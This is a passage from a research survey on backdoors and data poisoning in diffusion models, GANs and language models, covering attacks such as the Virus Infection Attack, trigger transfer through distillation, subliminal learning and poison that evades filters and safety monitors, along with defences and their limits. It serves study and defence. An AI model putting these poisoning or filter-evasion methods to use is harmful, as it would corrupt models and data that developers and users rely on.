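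Other attacks alter part of the picture. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) built backdoors that add a patch of pixels, replace one object with another, or change the style. To replace dogs with cats, they took captions of cat pictures, changed "cat" to "dog" and added the trigger. They then trained the model to respond to the edited caption as a clean copy would respond to the original. They also penalized the model when its response to ordinary captions differed from the clean copy's. The object attack needed at most 500 examples, and the quickest attack needed 2,000 training steps. The attacker must control the training process.

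If a diffusion model takes prompts, an attacker can link an input to a desired output just by editing the training data, because captioned data contain both. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of these attacks, describes one that only mislabels some training images with a prompt naming the target class and leaves the diffusion process unchanged. Chou and colleagues wrote in the VillanDiffusion paper that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models, which seems too strong for models that take prompts.

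An attacker can also plant a trigger through the training data alone in models that continue a sequence, because the data contain both the trigger and what follows it. This is how the poisoned DNA models learned their triggers. A hospital that trains a language model on doctors' notes would have to worry about anyone who can write a note. Planting a backdoor in a GAN's noise vector, by contrast, would require access to the training process or the model file.

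An attacker can also plant a prompt-based backdoor by changing only the model file. *BackdoorDM* lists EvilEdit, which uses model editing to plant the backdoor directly in the parameters. According to *BadBlocks* (2025), an attack called Gungnir uses a subtler trigger, the style of an input image, so there is no odd word or patch for a user to notice.

### Why quality checks miss the backdoor

A careful user of a downloaded model would generate images from ordinary noise and compute their FID against the dataset the developer says the model was trained on. A backdoored model can easily pass this test. When Chou and colleagues used BadDiffusion to poison half of a face model's training images, its FID was 10 percent better than the clean model's.

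Ordinary fine-tuning can raise the FID more than adding a backdoor does. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a clean CIFAR-10 model, its FID rose from 3.18 to 4.60. Adding a backdoor during the same amount of fine-tuning raised the average FID by at most another 0.20. A user who noticed the worse score would have no reason to suspect a backdoor rather than ordinary fine-tuning.

Drawing more samples may not expose a hidden trigger. Rawat and colleagues prove that if the trigger lies within the range of ordinary noise and the target is clearly different from normal data, some inputs close to the trigger must also produce abnormal outputs. This is because the usual neural networks are continuous, so their outputs can't jump straight from a normal image to the target. The chance of drawing one of these inputs is therefore above zero, but it can be extremely small.

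In one example, abnormal outputs appear whenever all 128 numbers in the noise vector are positive. Each number has a one-half chance of being positive, so the probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. Even a billion samples drawn every second since the Big Bang would be very unlikely to include an abnormal output.

Rawat and colleagues also drew a million samples from each of their generators and measured how close any sample came to the target, a cartoon devil's face. In a separate test, they used an optimisation algorithm to search for a noise vector that would reproduce the target. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The distances are squared differences, so a value near zero means the test found the target.

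| Generator | FID | Closest of a million samples | Closest in the guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 54.3 | 337 | 0.2 |
| TrAIL | 53.6 | 857 | 0.5 |
| ReD | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

None of the million-sample tests found the target. BAAAN's closest sample was much nearer to it than the clean generator's, but ReD and ReX were almost indistinguishable from the clean model. The guided search exposed every attack except ReX, but it was given the target image, a large advantage over a real defender. A hospital worried about leaked records could search for those of its own patients, but it couldn't search this way for a false pattern it didn't know about.

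### Searching the model for a backdoor

A defender who has the model file can inspect its structure and find a second generator attached with a switch, which no test of the outputs alone could detect. ReX left telltale blocks of zeros in the parameters of the small image models, but the altered layer in StyleGAN looked normal. Rawat and colleagues conclude that no single method finds every backdoor and recommend combining methods.

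The main defence for diffusion models is to reconstruct the trigger. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes an early defence, Elijah, which estimates a pattern that would shift the denoising process towards a target, then checks whether the model keeps producing the same image. If it does, Elijah fine-tunes the model to suppress the pattern's effect.

In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that Elijah worked well against BadDiffusion but much less reliably against VillanDiffusion. Its accuracy in telling clean models from backdoored ones fell to 62 percent for CIFAR-10 models with fast samplers and to 50 percent, about chance, for latent diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion.

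Diff-Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the generated images as similar as possible. A clean model can also have such patterns, but they usually produce a blank picture or meaningless noise, so Diff-Cleanse penalises outputs with too little or too much detail. It was 97 to 100 percent accurate against BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion in experiments on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Without this penalty, its accuracy fell to between 51 and 75 percent.

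These are strong results against known attacks, but the method depends on the trigger making the output less varied. An attacker could choose a varied target, such as patient records with a slightly raised readmission rate. Diff-Cleanse detected the TrojDiff models whose target was a whole class, but a class of horses or handwritten digits is much less varied than the full dataset.

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion attacks with one formula, using different coefficients for each. This helps explain why one defence can work against all three, but it is unclear how well that defence would work against an attack built differently. As the title indicates, the same framework can also strengthen a backdoor.

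### Removing it

Pruning removes the parts of a network that respond most to the trigger. Diff-Cleanse prunes 1 to 2 percent of the model's channels (groups of parameters that work together) and then fine-tunes the rest. This nearly eliminated the backdoors but raised the FID by about 3 to 4 points, which Jiang and colleagues consider a minor loss. However, Chen and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 models had FIDs of only about 4.7, so an increase of 4 would be substantial if the two papers' scores are comparable.

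Pruning gave mixed results for GANs. When Rawat and colleagues removed half the activations in one layer of their handwritten-digit models, the target image broke down for TrAIL, ReD and ReX but survived in the BAAAN model. Chou and colleagues tried another pruning method on BadDiffusion and found it so sensitive to its settings that doubling the learning rate made its error rise sharply.

Chou and colleagues had more success with clipping, which forces the predicted pixel values back into the normal range at each denoising step. They discovered by accident that it disabled the BadDiffusion backdoors without noticeably harming ordinary images, but warned that a more advanced attack might defeat it. About six months later, their VillanDiffusion paper confirmed this by showing that, with most of the faster samplers, clipping made clean images much worse and left the backdoor working.

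### Screening prompts

Defences for text-to-image models often check each prompt as it arrives. T2IShield looks for unusual patterns in cross-attention, the part of the model that links words to regions of the image. UFID makes small changes to the prompt and compares the resulting images. If the images stay suspiciously similar, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the prompt.

Newer attacks indicate that prompt-based backdoors may be harder to counter than Jiang and colleagues suggested in 2024, when they wrote that defenders could check the text encoder or the distribution of generated images. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a trigger based on the meaning of a prompt instead of a particular word or sentence structure. The attack spreads the trigger's effect across the cross-attention patterns, which lets it evade existing prompt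 checks. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) also reports that these checks become substantially less effective against subtle triggers, and proposes revealing such triggers by rescaling the cross-attention.

Other recent defences inspect the generation process. NaviT2I monitors how strongly neurons respond during the early steps, since a trigger word often causes large changes in those responses. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) compares the noise predicted at neighbouring steps and flags samples that differ too much from a clean baseline. Both need access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send prompts to an online service couldn't use them.

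Researchers are also testing defences on newer models. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers five attacks and three versions of Stable Diffusion, including version 3.5, which has a different network design from its predecessors. The test set for each attack has 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 with the trigger. A prompt screen that scores well on such a test could protect a model in use. But it may not show before release whether an unfamiliar model contains a backdoor, because the developer has no triggered prompts to try.

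## Does poison pass to models trained on the synthetic data?

A language model trained on text that another model wrote may also learn whatever an attacker taught the other model. Researchers measure this with the infection rate, the share of synthetic samples that contain the attacker's content, and the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attacked model does what the attacker wanted. They measure the attack success rate for both the upstream model, which wrote the text, and the downstream model, which was trained on it.

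Early results suggested that poison rarely gets into synthetic data. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models by standard methods, asked them ordinary questions and searched the answers for the planted content. They report finding it in less than 0.1 percent of answers, although most of the same models reliably misbehaved when a question touched the poisoned topic or contained the trigger.

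### Why ordinary poison gets diluted

The downstream developer, not the attacker, chooses which queries to send to the poisoned upstream model. These queries usually come from public datasets, real users or paid writers, and few of them concern any one topic. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million queries. In four pairings of a poisoned topic with a dataset, 0.09, 0.23, 0.24 and 0.00 percent of the queries were relevant to the topic.

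Suppose that a share q of the queries concerns the poisoned topic, and that the model gives the attacker's content in a share s of its answers to them. Suppose also that the content slips into a share f of the answers on other subjects. Then

infection rate = q · s + (1 − q) · f

With ordinary poisoning, f is close to zero, so the infection rate can hardly exceed q.

Suppose the hospital's provider trains a language model on doctors' notes and uses it to generate 10,000 synthetic ones. An attacker has planted notes claiming that a rare drug damages the kidneys, and the claim appears in 90 percent of the synthetic notes about patients on that drug. If one request in 500 concerns such a patient, 20 of the synthetic notes mention the drug and 18 contain the claim, an infection rate of 0.18 percent. Planting many more notes could add only two more infected notes, because only 20 mention the drug.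 Liang and colleagues similarly argue that even a poisoning rate of 40 percent would not make ordinary poison spread.

The protection depends entirely on what the researchers request. If they requested only notes about patients on the rare drug, 9,000 of the 10,000 notes would contain the false claim. A table generator that takes no requests offers no such protection, because it draws rows from everything it has learned.

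The detailed results also don't all match the headline figure. Liang and colleagues list infection rates for 21 combinations of an ordinary attack and a goal. Nine of the rates are above 0.1 percent, and all but one of the 21 are below 0.5 percent. The highest, 1.10 percent, is for a false mathematical fact that the attacker planted as free-standing text. This rate is several times the share of relevant queries in any of the datasets, so the model probably inserted the false fact into some answers on other subjects.

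Another of the goals, making the model recommend a particular company, failed because the ordinary attacks succeeded in only 0 and 5 percent of trials on the upstream model itself. That left little poisoned behavior to pass on through the synthetic data.

### Planting the content in ordinary answers

Liang and colleagues designed the Virus Infection Attack (VIA) to raise f. Ordinary poisoning adds separate training examples about the target topic. VIA instead inserts the attacker's content into answers about other topics, as a computer virus attaches to a healthy program. The model then learns to produce that content whatever the question is about.

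The attacker can refine the attack by placing the content after common short phrases that many different continuations could follow, because the model does not strongly predict any other text there. The attacker can also have a language model write connecting sentences so that the insertion reads more smoothly. To spread a backdoor, the attacker inserts the trigger and the desired response as ordinary text.

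The experiments used Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and training sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 2 percent (80 or 100) were poisoned. The attacker had three data-poisoning goals: spreading an opinion about a politician, teaching a false value for a mathematical constant, and recommending one technology company above all others. The table shows the infection rates in percent.

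| Where the content was planted | Opinion | False fact | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In separate questions and answers | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| At the start of ordinary answers | 1.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| At the end of ordinary answers | 77.96 | 0.22 | 73.38 |
| At random points in ordinary answers | 65.14 | 40.38 | 66.74 |
| After chosen three-word phrases | 72.44 | 28.68 | 66.14 |
| After chosen four-word phrases | 85.64 | 62.38 | 87.82 |
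| In answers on related subjects, with connecting text | 22.98 | 14.48 | 58.00 |

Most of the increase comes simply from using ordinary answers. Random placement alone infected 40 to 67 percent of the synthetic data, and for the false fact it did better than the chosen three-word phrases. Searching for good phrases clearly helped only with four-word phrases.

Liang and colleagues write that the infection rate was much higher than the 2 percent poisoning rate in every configuration, but their table contradicts this for content placed at the start of an answer and for the false fact placed at the end. The high rates are also surprising, because a model that faithfully copied its training data would add the planted sentence to about 2 percent of its answers, not 70 or 80 percent. The paper's mathematical argument is about where best to place the content and doesn't explain this amplification,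 so an independent replication is especially desirable.

Connecting text reduced the infection rate but made the attack on the upstream model more reliable. With it, the attack succeeded in 78 percent of trials for the opinion, 100 percent for the false fact and 84 percent for the recommendation. Without it, on the same kind of related answers, the figures were 46, 100 and 63 percent. These percentages are rough, because they match multiples of 1/41 for the opinion and 1/19 for the other goals, which suggests test sets of only 41 and 19 questions. If so, the gain for the recommendation was four answers.

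### Spreading a backdoor

Liang and colleagues also combined VIA with five existing backdoor attacks. The triggers were meant to make the model answer harmful requests, reply negatively or refuse to help. Adding VIA raised the infection rate from at most 0.45 percent to between 22 and 67 percent.

VIA weakened the backdoor in the upstream model. For negative replies, four of the five ordinary attacks succeeded in at least 95 percent of trials, but with VIA none exceeded 66 percent. Planting half the poisoned examples in the ordinary way and half by VIA restored the success rate to between 98 and 100 percent for those four attacks, with infection rates of 61 to 71 percent.

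For harmful requests, the success rate was similar with VIA (86 to 93 percent) and without it (85 to 90 percent). This is hard to interpret because the table doesn't include a rate for an unpoisoned model, and a model without safety training might answer many harmful requests even without a trigger.

Liang and colleagues trained a new model on the synthetic data, used it to generate data for the next, and continued for five generations. They graph the results but don't list the values. Ordinary poisoning lost most of its effect after the first generation, while VIA's success rate stayed roughly stable and sometimes rose. They describe success on downstream models as comparable to that on the poisoned upstream models. But they caution that combining VIA with ordinary poisoning may not produce a strong backdoor downstream, since the downstream model is trained mainly on the VIA text.

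The infection rate can overstate the harm. Some of the published synthetic samples contain the false value of the constant but correct it in the same sentence. These samples still count as infected, although a model trained on them might learn the correction.

### Would anyone notice?

The planted content is in plain words and often obviously out of place. One poisoned training example is a travel itinerary for Africa with a remark about an American politician in the middle. At an infection rate of 70 percent, anyone who read a few dozen synthetic answers would notice the same remark repeatedly. A developer who never reads the data could miss it, and an attacker might choose a less conspicuous message.

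Liang and colleagues propose a detector that flags text with sudden jumps in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each piece of text. They tested it on equal numbers of clean and poisoned training examples. It caught 87 percent of the poisoned examples when the poisoned content was inserted at random points, 46 percent when the attacker chose the phrases, and 29 percent when the attacker also added connecting text. In each case, it wrongly flagged 13.6 percent of the clean examples.

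These false alarms matter more in a realistic dataset, where poison is rare. In 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, the detector would find about 29 of the smoothest insertions and wrongly flag 666 clean examples. A reviewer would have to read about 24 flagged examples to find one poisoned example. A wider detection window reduced the false alarm rate to 4.8 percent but caught only 12 percent of the same insertions. Liang and colleagues call their defences preliminary and acknowledge that these defences fail against the advanced versions of the attack.

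### When the requests match the poison

An attacker doesn't need VIA if the developer's requests are predictable. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, studied distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They assumed the attacker works for a contractor who supplies some of the teacher's training examples. The attacker has no access to the student's training but knows what kinds of questions the developer will ask the teacher.

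In one scenario, the teacher summarises product reviews and adds a recommendation for an online shop. The attacker plants poisoned examples of that task only, so the model behaves normally on other tasks. With 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25 percent of the training data, the targeted attack led the teacher to give biased answers 69.4 percent of the time and the student 76.9 percent of the time.

This result is compatible with dilution. In the formula for the infection rate, q is 1 for the attacked task's part of the synthetic data, because every request for that task matches the poison. The teacher needed only a few bad examples to learn the bias, a poisoning rate of a fraction of a percent, but almost 70 percent of the answers the student then trained on for that task were biased.

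Chaudhari and colleagues also tried to spread bias to as many tasks as possible. On tasks it had not been trained on, the student gave biased answers roughly 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher. The experiments covered six kinds of bias, including phishing links and insecure code, none of which needed a trigger.

When a developer uses a language model to rewrite existing documents, the request can also closely match the poison, because it includes the poisoned document. Some developers rewrite web pages this way to get cleaner training text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted several kinds of poison into web pages and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. In this kind of attack, the attacker corrupts the generator's input without changing the generator.

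| Planted content | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer to a question | 70.0% |
| Trigger attached to that harmful question | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the artificial strings but kept most of the readable content. The harmful answers usually remained without the trigger, so a model trained on the rewritten pages might learn the harmful material but not learn to respond to the trigger. The attacker's best choice for this pipeline is therefore a false claim in fluent prose, which also looks the most like ordinary writing. The test measured how much poison remained in the rewritten pages, not its effect on a model trained on them.

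### Hidden patterns in synthetic images

An attacker can predict requests for synthetic data especially easily when the data will be used to train an image classifier. A developer training a classifier to recognize ten kinds of object will ask the generator for pictures of all ten, including the one the attacker has chosen. *Data-Chain Backdoor* describes an attack that relies on this.

An attacker trains or fine-tunes a diffusion model on images in which a faint pattern covers every picture of one class, then publishes the model. A user who types an ordinary prompt such as "golf ball" gets a correct picture of a golf ball, but with the pattern in it. A classifier trained on such pictures learns to associate the pattern with golf balls. The attacker can then add the pattern to a photograph of something else, and the classifier will label it a golf ball.

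In this attack, the generator adds the pattern whenever anyone asks for the chosen class, and the pattern becomes the trigger for the downstream classifier. In the diffusion backdoors that Chou and colleagues built, by contrast, the generator needs a trigger to produce the attacker's image.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and mixed equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The chosen class made up a tenth of the synthetic images, so the effective poisoning rate was 5 percent of the whole training set. In a weaker version, only half of that class's images carried the pattern when the generator was trained, for a nominal rate of 2.5 percent. The table compares the attack success rates with those from poisoning the classifier's real training data directly at the same poisoning rates. The names in the table refer to different kinds of pattern.

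| Pattern | Direct, 5% | Through generator, 5% | Direct, 2.5% | Through generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 76.3 |
| LC | 67.3 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Narcissus | 98.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 58.6 |
| COMBAT | 97.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 63.5 |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7 | 79.8 | 93.3 | 65.2 |

At the higher rate, the simple patterns (SIG and LC) kept their full effect through the generator. Among the finely detailed patterns, COMBAT lost almost a quarter of its effect and Narcissus more than a third. U-COMBAT, a smoother version of COMBAT that uses the same pattern for the whole class, lost slightly less than COMBAT. At the lower rate, every attack was weaker through the generator, because a diffusion model trained on the class both with and without the pattern reproduces it less consistently.

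The developer would have little reason to suspect poisoning, because adding images from the poisoned generator still improved the classifier's accuracy on clean images. That accuracy was 93.8 percent when the classifier was trained only on real data, 94.5 percent with added images from a clean generator, and 94.2 to 94.4 percent with added images from a generator poisoned at the higher rate. Only a comparison with a clean generator would have revealed the small loss.

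### Cheaper attacks and larger images

The attack also worked on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, when the attacker trained a diffusion model from scratch. SIG succeeded in 66.8 percent of trials and U-COMBAT in 51.6 percent, compared with about 75 percent for direct poisoning with either pattern. Accuracy on clean images was 84.4 percent with SIG and 85.6 percent with U-COMBAT, compared with 86.2 percent with a clean generator and 82.4 percent without synthetic images.

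An attacker can save a lot of computing by starting from a public model such as Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning it on ten classes took one GPU-hour, while training a comparable type of model from scratch on 200 classes took 393 hours on faster GPUs. But simple fine-tuning barely worked. With the COMBAT pattern, the attack succeeded in only 2.5 percent of trials. Stable Diffusion compresses images before working on them, which blurs fine patterns, and denoising smooths away much of what remains.

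With a smoother pattern and extra penalties during training, the success rate rose to 46.5 percent. One of these penalties keeps the pattern out of the other classes. Without that penalty, the success rate was 0.2 percent, because a pattern that appears in every class doesn't help the classifier identify golf balls.

The fine-tuning results make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers used stronger patterns to test the classifiers than they used in training. The U-COMBAT pattern was 2.5 times as strong as in training, and the SIG pattern was 25 percent stronger. They describe both as still faint. Even with the stronger patterns, the 46.5 percent success rate is well below the near-certain success of some direct attacks.

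Developers with few real images depend most on synthetic ones, so the researchers tested two such cases. In the first, they trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a general image-recognition model, using only synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and the attack succeeded in up to 64.5 percent of trials. In the second, each class had 5 real images and 800 synthetic ones. The synthetic images raised accuracy by more than 10 percent, and the backdoor still worked.

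The researchers also tried two standard defences on the finished classifiers. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that respond weakly to clean images, but no setting they tried kept accuracy high and the attack's success rate low. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and tests whether one is an outlier, but it did not flag the backdoored models.

These defences examine the classifier, but a developer can also inspect the synthetic images. If the pattern is the same throughout a class, averaging thousands of images should blur the objects and leave the pattern visible, especially when compared with an average of real images. This check would be weaker against patterns that change from image to image.

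Most of the evidence so far comes from diffusion models. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether such backdoors spread the same way through flow-based generators.

### What the attacker controls, and what a reader can see

VIA overcomes dilution by making the poisoned content appear in answers to any question, while the data-chain attack ties it to a request that the developer is almost certain to make.

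| | Virus Infection Attack | Data-chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Some of the upstream model's training text | The diffusion model, before the developer downloads it |
| Outside the attacker's control | The questions and the downstream training | The prompts and the downstream training |
| Content in the synthetic data | A readable sentence, often out of place | A faint pattern in a correctly labelled picture |
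| Reach | Up to 88% of answers | Images of one class, a tenth of a balanced set of ten classes |

VIA needs less access, since anyone who can contribute training text might attempt it, but a person reading the output has a good chance of noticing. The data-chain attack requires control of a model that others will choose to use, but its images can pass a check of both their content and their labels. If the hospital used synthetic X-rays, a clerk could plant a false sentence in the reports, but someone would have to tamper with the image generator to hide a pattern in the scans of one disease.

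### Can a hidden trigger survive distillation?

When a backdoored language model answers clean questions, its text contains little evidence of the backdoor. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested whether a student model could still acquire the backdoor by learning from the teacher's logits, the scores that determine how probable each possible next word is. Unlike the text alone, these scores include information about likely words that the teacher did not write.

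Six existing backdoors designed to make a model answer harmful requests did not spread from teacher models to student models through distillation. The attacks succeeded in 10 to 93 percent of trials on the teachers, but in less than 6 percent on the students. The trigger words appeared in only about 1 percent of the questions used for distillation, so the students had almost no examples of the backdoors to learn from.

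De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from several words that are common separately but almost never appear together by accident, so the teacher behaves normally. But each word on its own slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the attacker's response, and the student trains on those shifts thousands of times. The transfer weakened when the researchers removed the questions containing any of the words.

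In tests with Llama 3 models, the new backdoor worked on student models in up to about 60 percent of trials with harmful requests. The attacker has to guess which public dataset the developer will use, but guessing a dataset with similar language was often enough. A harmless version, which made the model answer in French, had a success rate of 50 to 69 percent on students from other model families.

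Some of the backdoor's apparent success with harmful requests came from distillation, which had damaged the students' general safety training. A student from the Qwen family gave harmful answers in 63 percent of trials with the trigger, but also in 45 percent without it. When a Llama 2 teacher trained a Mistral student, the rate was 21 percent with or without the trigger. A developer could discover this damage without knowing the trigger.

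Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared students trained on a teacher's logits with students trained on its text. They gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse requests, tested four triggers, and trained four small students on 3,000 examples per run. The teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Students trained on text refused 1.7 percent of such requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2 percent for the original models. Those trained on logits refused 20.5 percent on average and 85.5 percent in the most successful case.

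That case used a trigger modelled on De Muri and colleagues', and it transferred no more successfully than the others through text alone. A developer who receives only synthetic text therefore seems much safer from this kind of backdoor than one who copies the teacher's probabilities, although most of the results come from a single training run.

A test that searched only for the exact refusal sentence taught to the teacher models would have missed the transfer. Mansurov and colleagues found that sentence in none of the students' answers, because the students had learned to refuse in different words. The reported rates come from a language model that judged each answer and agreed with human reviewers on 98 percent of a sample of 50.

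Text can still pass on other things a teacher has learned. In the same experiments, students picked up knowledge from a set of test questions through the teacher's ordinary answers and even lists of numbers. When the smallest student was trained on number lists from a teacher that had been trained on science questions, its score on a related test rose from 50.0 to 56.3 percent. With lists from a teacher without that training, its score fell to 47.4 percent. This knowledge affects the teacher's output broadly, whereas the backdoor changes it only when the trigger appears.

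Adding clean data to a poisoned set doesn't always protect the student model. *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) tested a backdoor triggered by a person's first name. Students trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to 13.5 percent of prompts containing the name, even with 300,000 examples. When the training data also included clean examples from the teacher, the rate reached 74.6 percent. With clean examples from the original, unaltered model instead, it reached at most 33.6 percent. The clean examples may help the student learn that the name makes the difference, so a developer who dilutes suspicious data with more output from the same teacher could strengthen the backdoor.

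## Can filtering or privacy noise remove the poison?

A developer who can't be sure the training data are clean can remove suspicious records, rewrite every record, or limit how much each record influences the model. These defences could keep the model from learning the poison, whereas a search for triggers happens after the generator is trained.

### What filters catch and miss

An outlier filter removes records that lie far from the others. It would catch a patient aged 430 but miss a false link between a drug and readmission, because the poisoned rows describe ordinary patients. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* argues that outlier filters, clustering and checks for unusual activity inside the model would all miss its attack, because the attack spreads a small change over many records and no single record stands out. The paper does not test these defenses.

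The attack's designers propose flagging the pairs of features with the most extreme mutual information, then making each pair independent by relabelling or resampling records or by reversing the attack. In the hospital's table, this would probably erase the real association between age and diagnosis and leave the much weaker false one. The designers acknowledge that resampling could also leave too little data. Reversing the attack works well only if the hospital knows the true correlation. The hospital could then set x to −0.01 and restore the original readmission rates, though not the original rows.

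Text filters look for odd wording or harmful content. Liang and colleagues' perplexity detector caught only 29 percent of their smoothest insertions. Such a detector should do even worse when a language model wrote the whole poisoned text, because that text is predictable throughout.

In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a word-frequency filter and a language model acting as a judge were first checked on an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word, and each caught every poisoned example. The filters were then tried on short answers to everyday requests, written by a model with a hidden preference for a subject such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. These answers did not openly mention the subject, and the filters flagged at most 5.8 percent of them, about the same share they flagged in clean data.

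Models trained on the remaining answers still learned the preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject when asked for a favourite, averaged over four subjects. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of answers | 59.8 |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean copy of the dataset | 60.8 |
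| Isolation forest, an outlier filter | 56.5 |
| Language-model judge with a full description of the attack | 50.3 |
| Activation clustering | 49.8 |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32.5 |
| Classifier trained on known poisoned examples | 31.5 |

Draganov and colleagues say the attack survived 11 defences, counting the random removal. Paraphrasing nearly halved the average success rate on this model, although they call the reductions from it and from their strongest filters marginal. The classifier stopped the attack completely for one of the four subjects, but a real defender could hardly build it, because training it required thousands of examples of the same attack on the same subjects.

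Every answer in these datasets was poisoned, which is realistic only if the developer takes all the data from one bad source. In a further test, the attack's strength depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Mixing in answers from other sources would therefore weaken this attack.

An attacker who can practise against a filter has a further advantage. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. The monitor resembled those that Anthropic uses in production alongside other defences.

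### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Content filtering relies on harmful data having harmful content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception they called subliminal learning, in which a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers containing anything but numbers and separators, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

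The teacher and student must normally share a base model, the version from which both start. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, outline Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which concerns the direction of training. Suppose both models start with the same parameters and the teacher's then move by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that shows how each output on the training prompts responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

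η · JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

Δᵀ(η · JᵀJΔ) = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, even if the prompts are only about numbers. A student that started from different parameters would have a different J, and the overlap could be negative. The argument assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed by one small step, so it does not strictly apply to Nief and colleagues' teachers, which only received an instruction.

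The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student under a standing instruction that named it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 97.9 percent of its answers when given the same instruction, but in 0.9 percent when the instruction named it Qwen. An untrained model mentioned them in 8.9 percent.

Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Subliminal learning was strongest with additions of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They conclude that it is a by-product of LoRA. *Homeopathic Learning* gives evidence that this is not true in general, because a Gemma model in its experiments also learned a hidden trait when the researchers trained all its parameters, although the trait faded in most of those runs as training continued.

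Choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher should block hidden traits carried by number lists, but it failed against Draganov and colleagues' attack. Answers from a Gemma teacher passed a preference for Ronald Reagan to a Llama model, which named him in 74 percent of trials, and to a Qwen model, which did so in 96 percent. Draganov and colleagues suggest that ordinary prose, unlike random numbers, can carry a preference across families because different models learn similar associations between subjects and writing styles.

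### Clean data that strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* also describes a number-list experiment in which adding clean data made a backdoor work, although developers often expect clean data to dilute poison. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a user with a certain first name. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German in 72 percent of trials that mentioned the name and in none of the others.

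Extra training does not explain the difference. Students trained for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4 percent of trials.

In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the student can't tell which one goes with German. Clean lists show the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. The researchers express this in a simple regression model that predicts the fraction L of the teacher's trait that the student will show:

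L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c) ]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76 percent.

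The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help the attacker, and in this experiment the student never answered in German when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers. But the formula doesn't explain why Gemma learned the trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

These findings are compatible with the dilution that Draganov and colleagues observed, because their main attack had no trigger. When *Homeopathic Learning* removed the names from all the lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings tested. Clean data can make a model's bad behaviour more specific to a trigger by contrast with the poisoned data, but only if the poisoned data contains a trigger.

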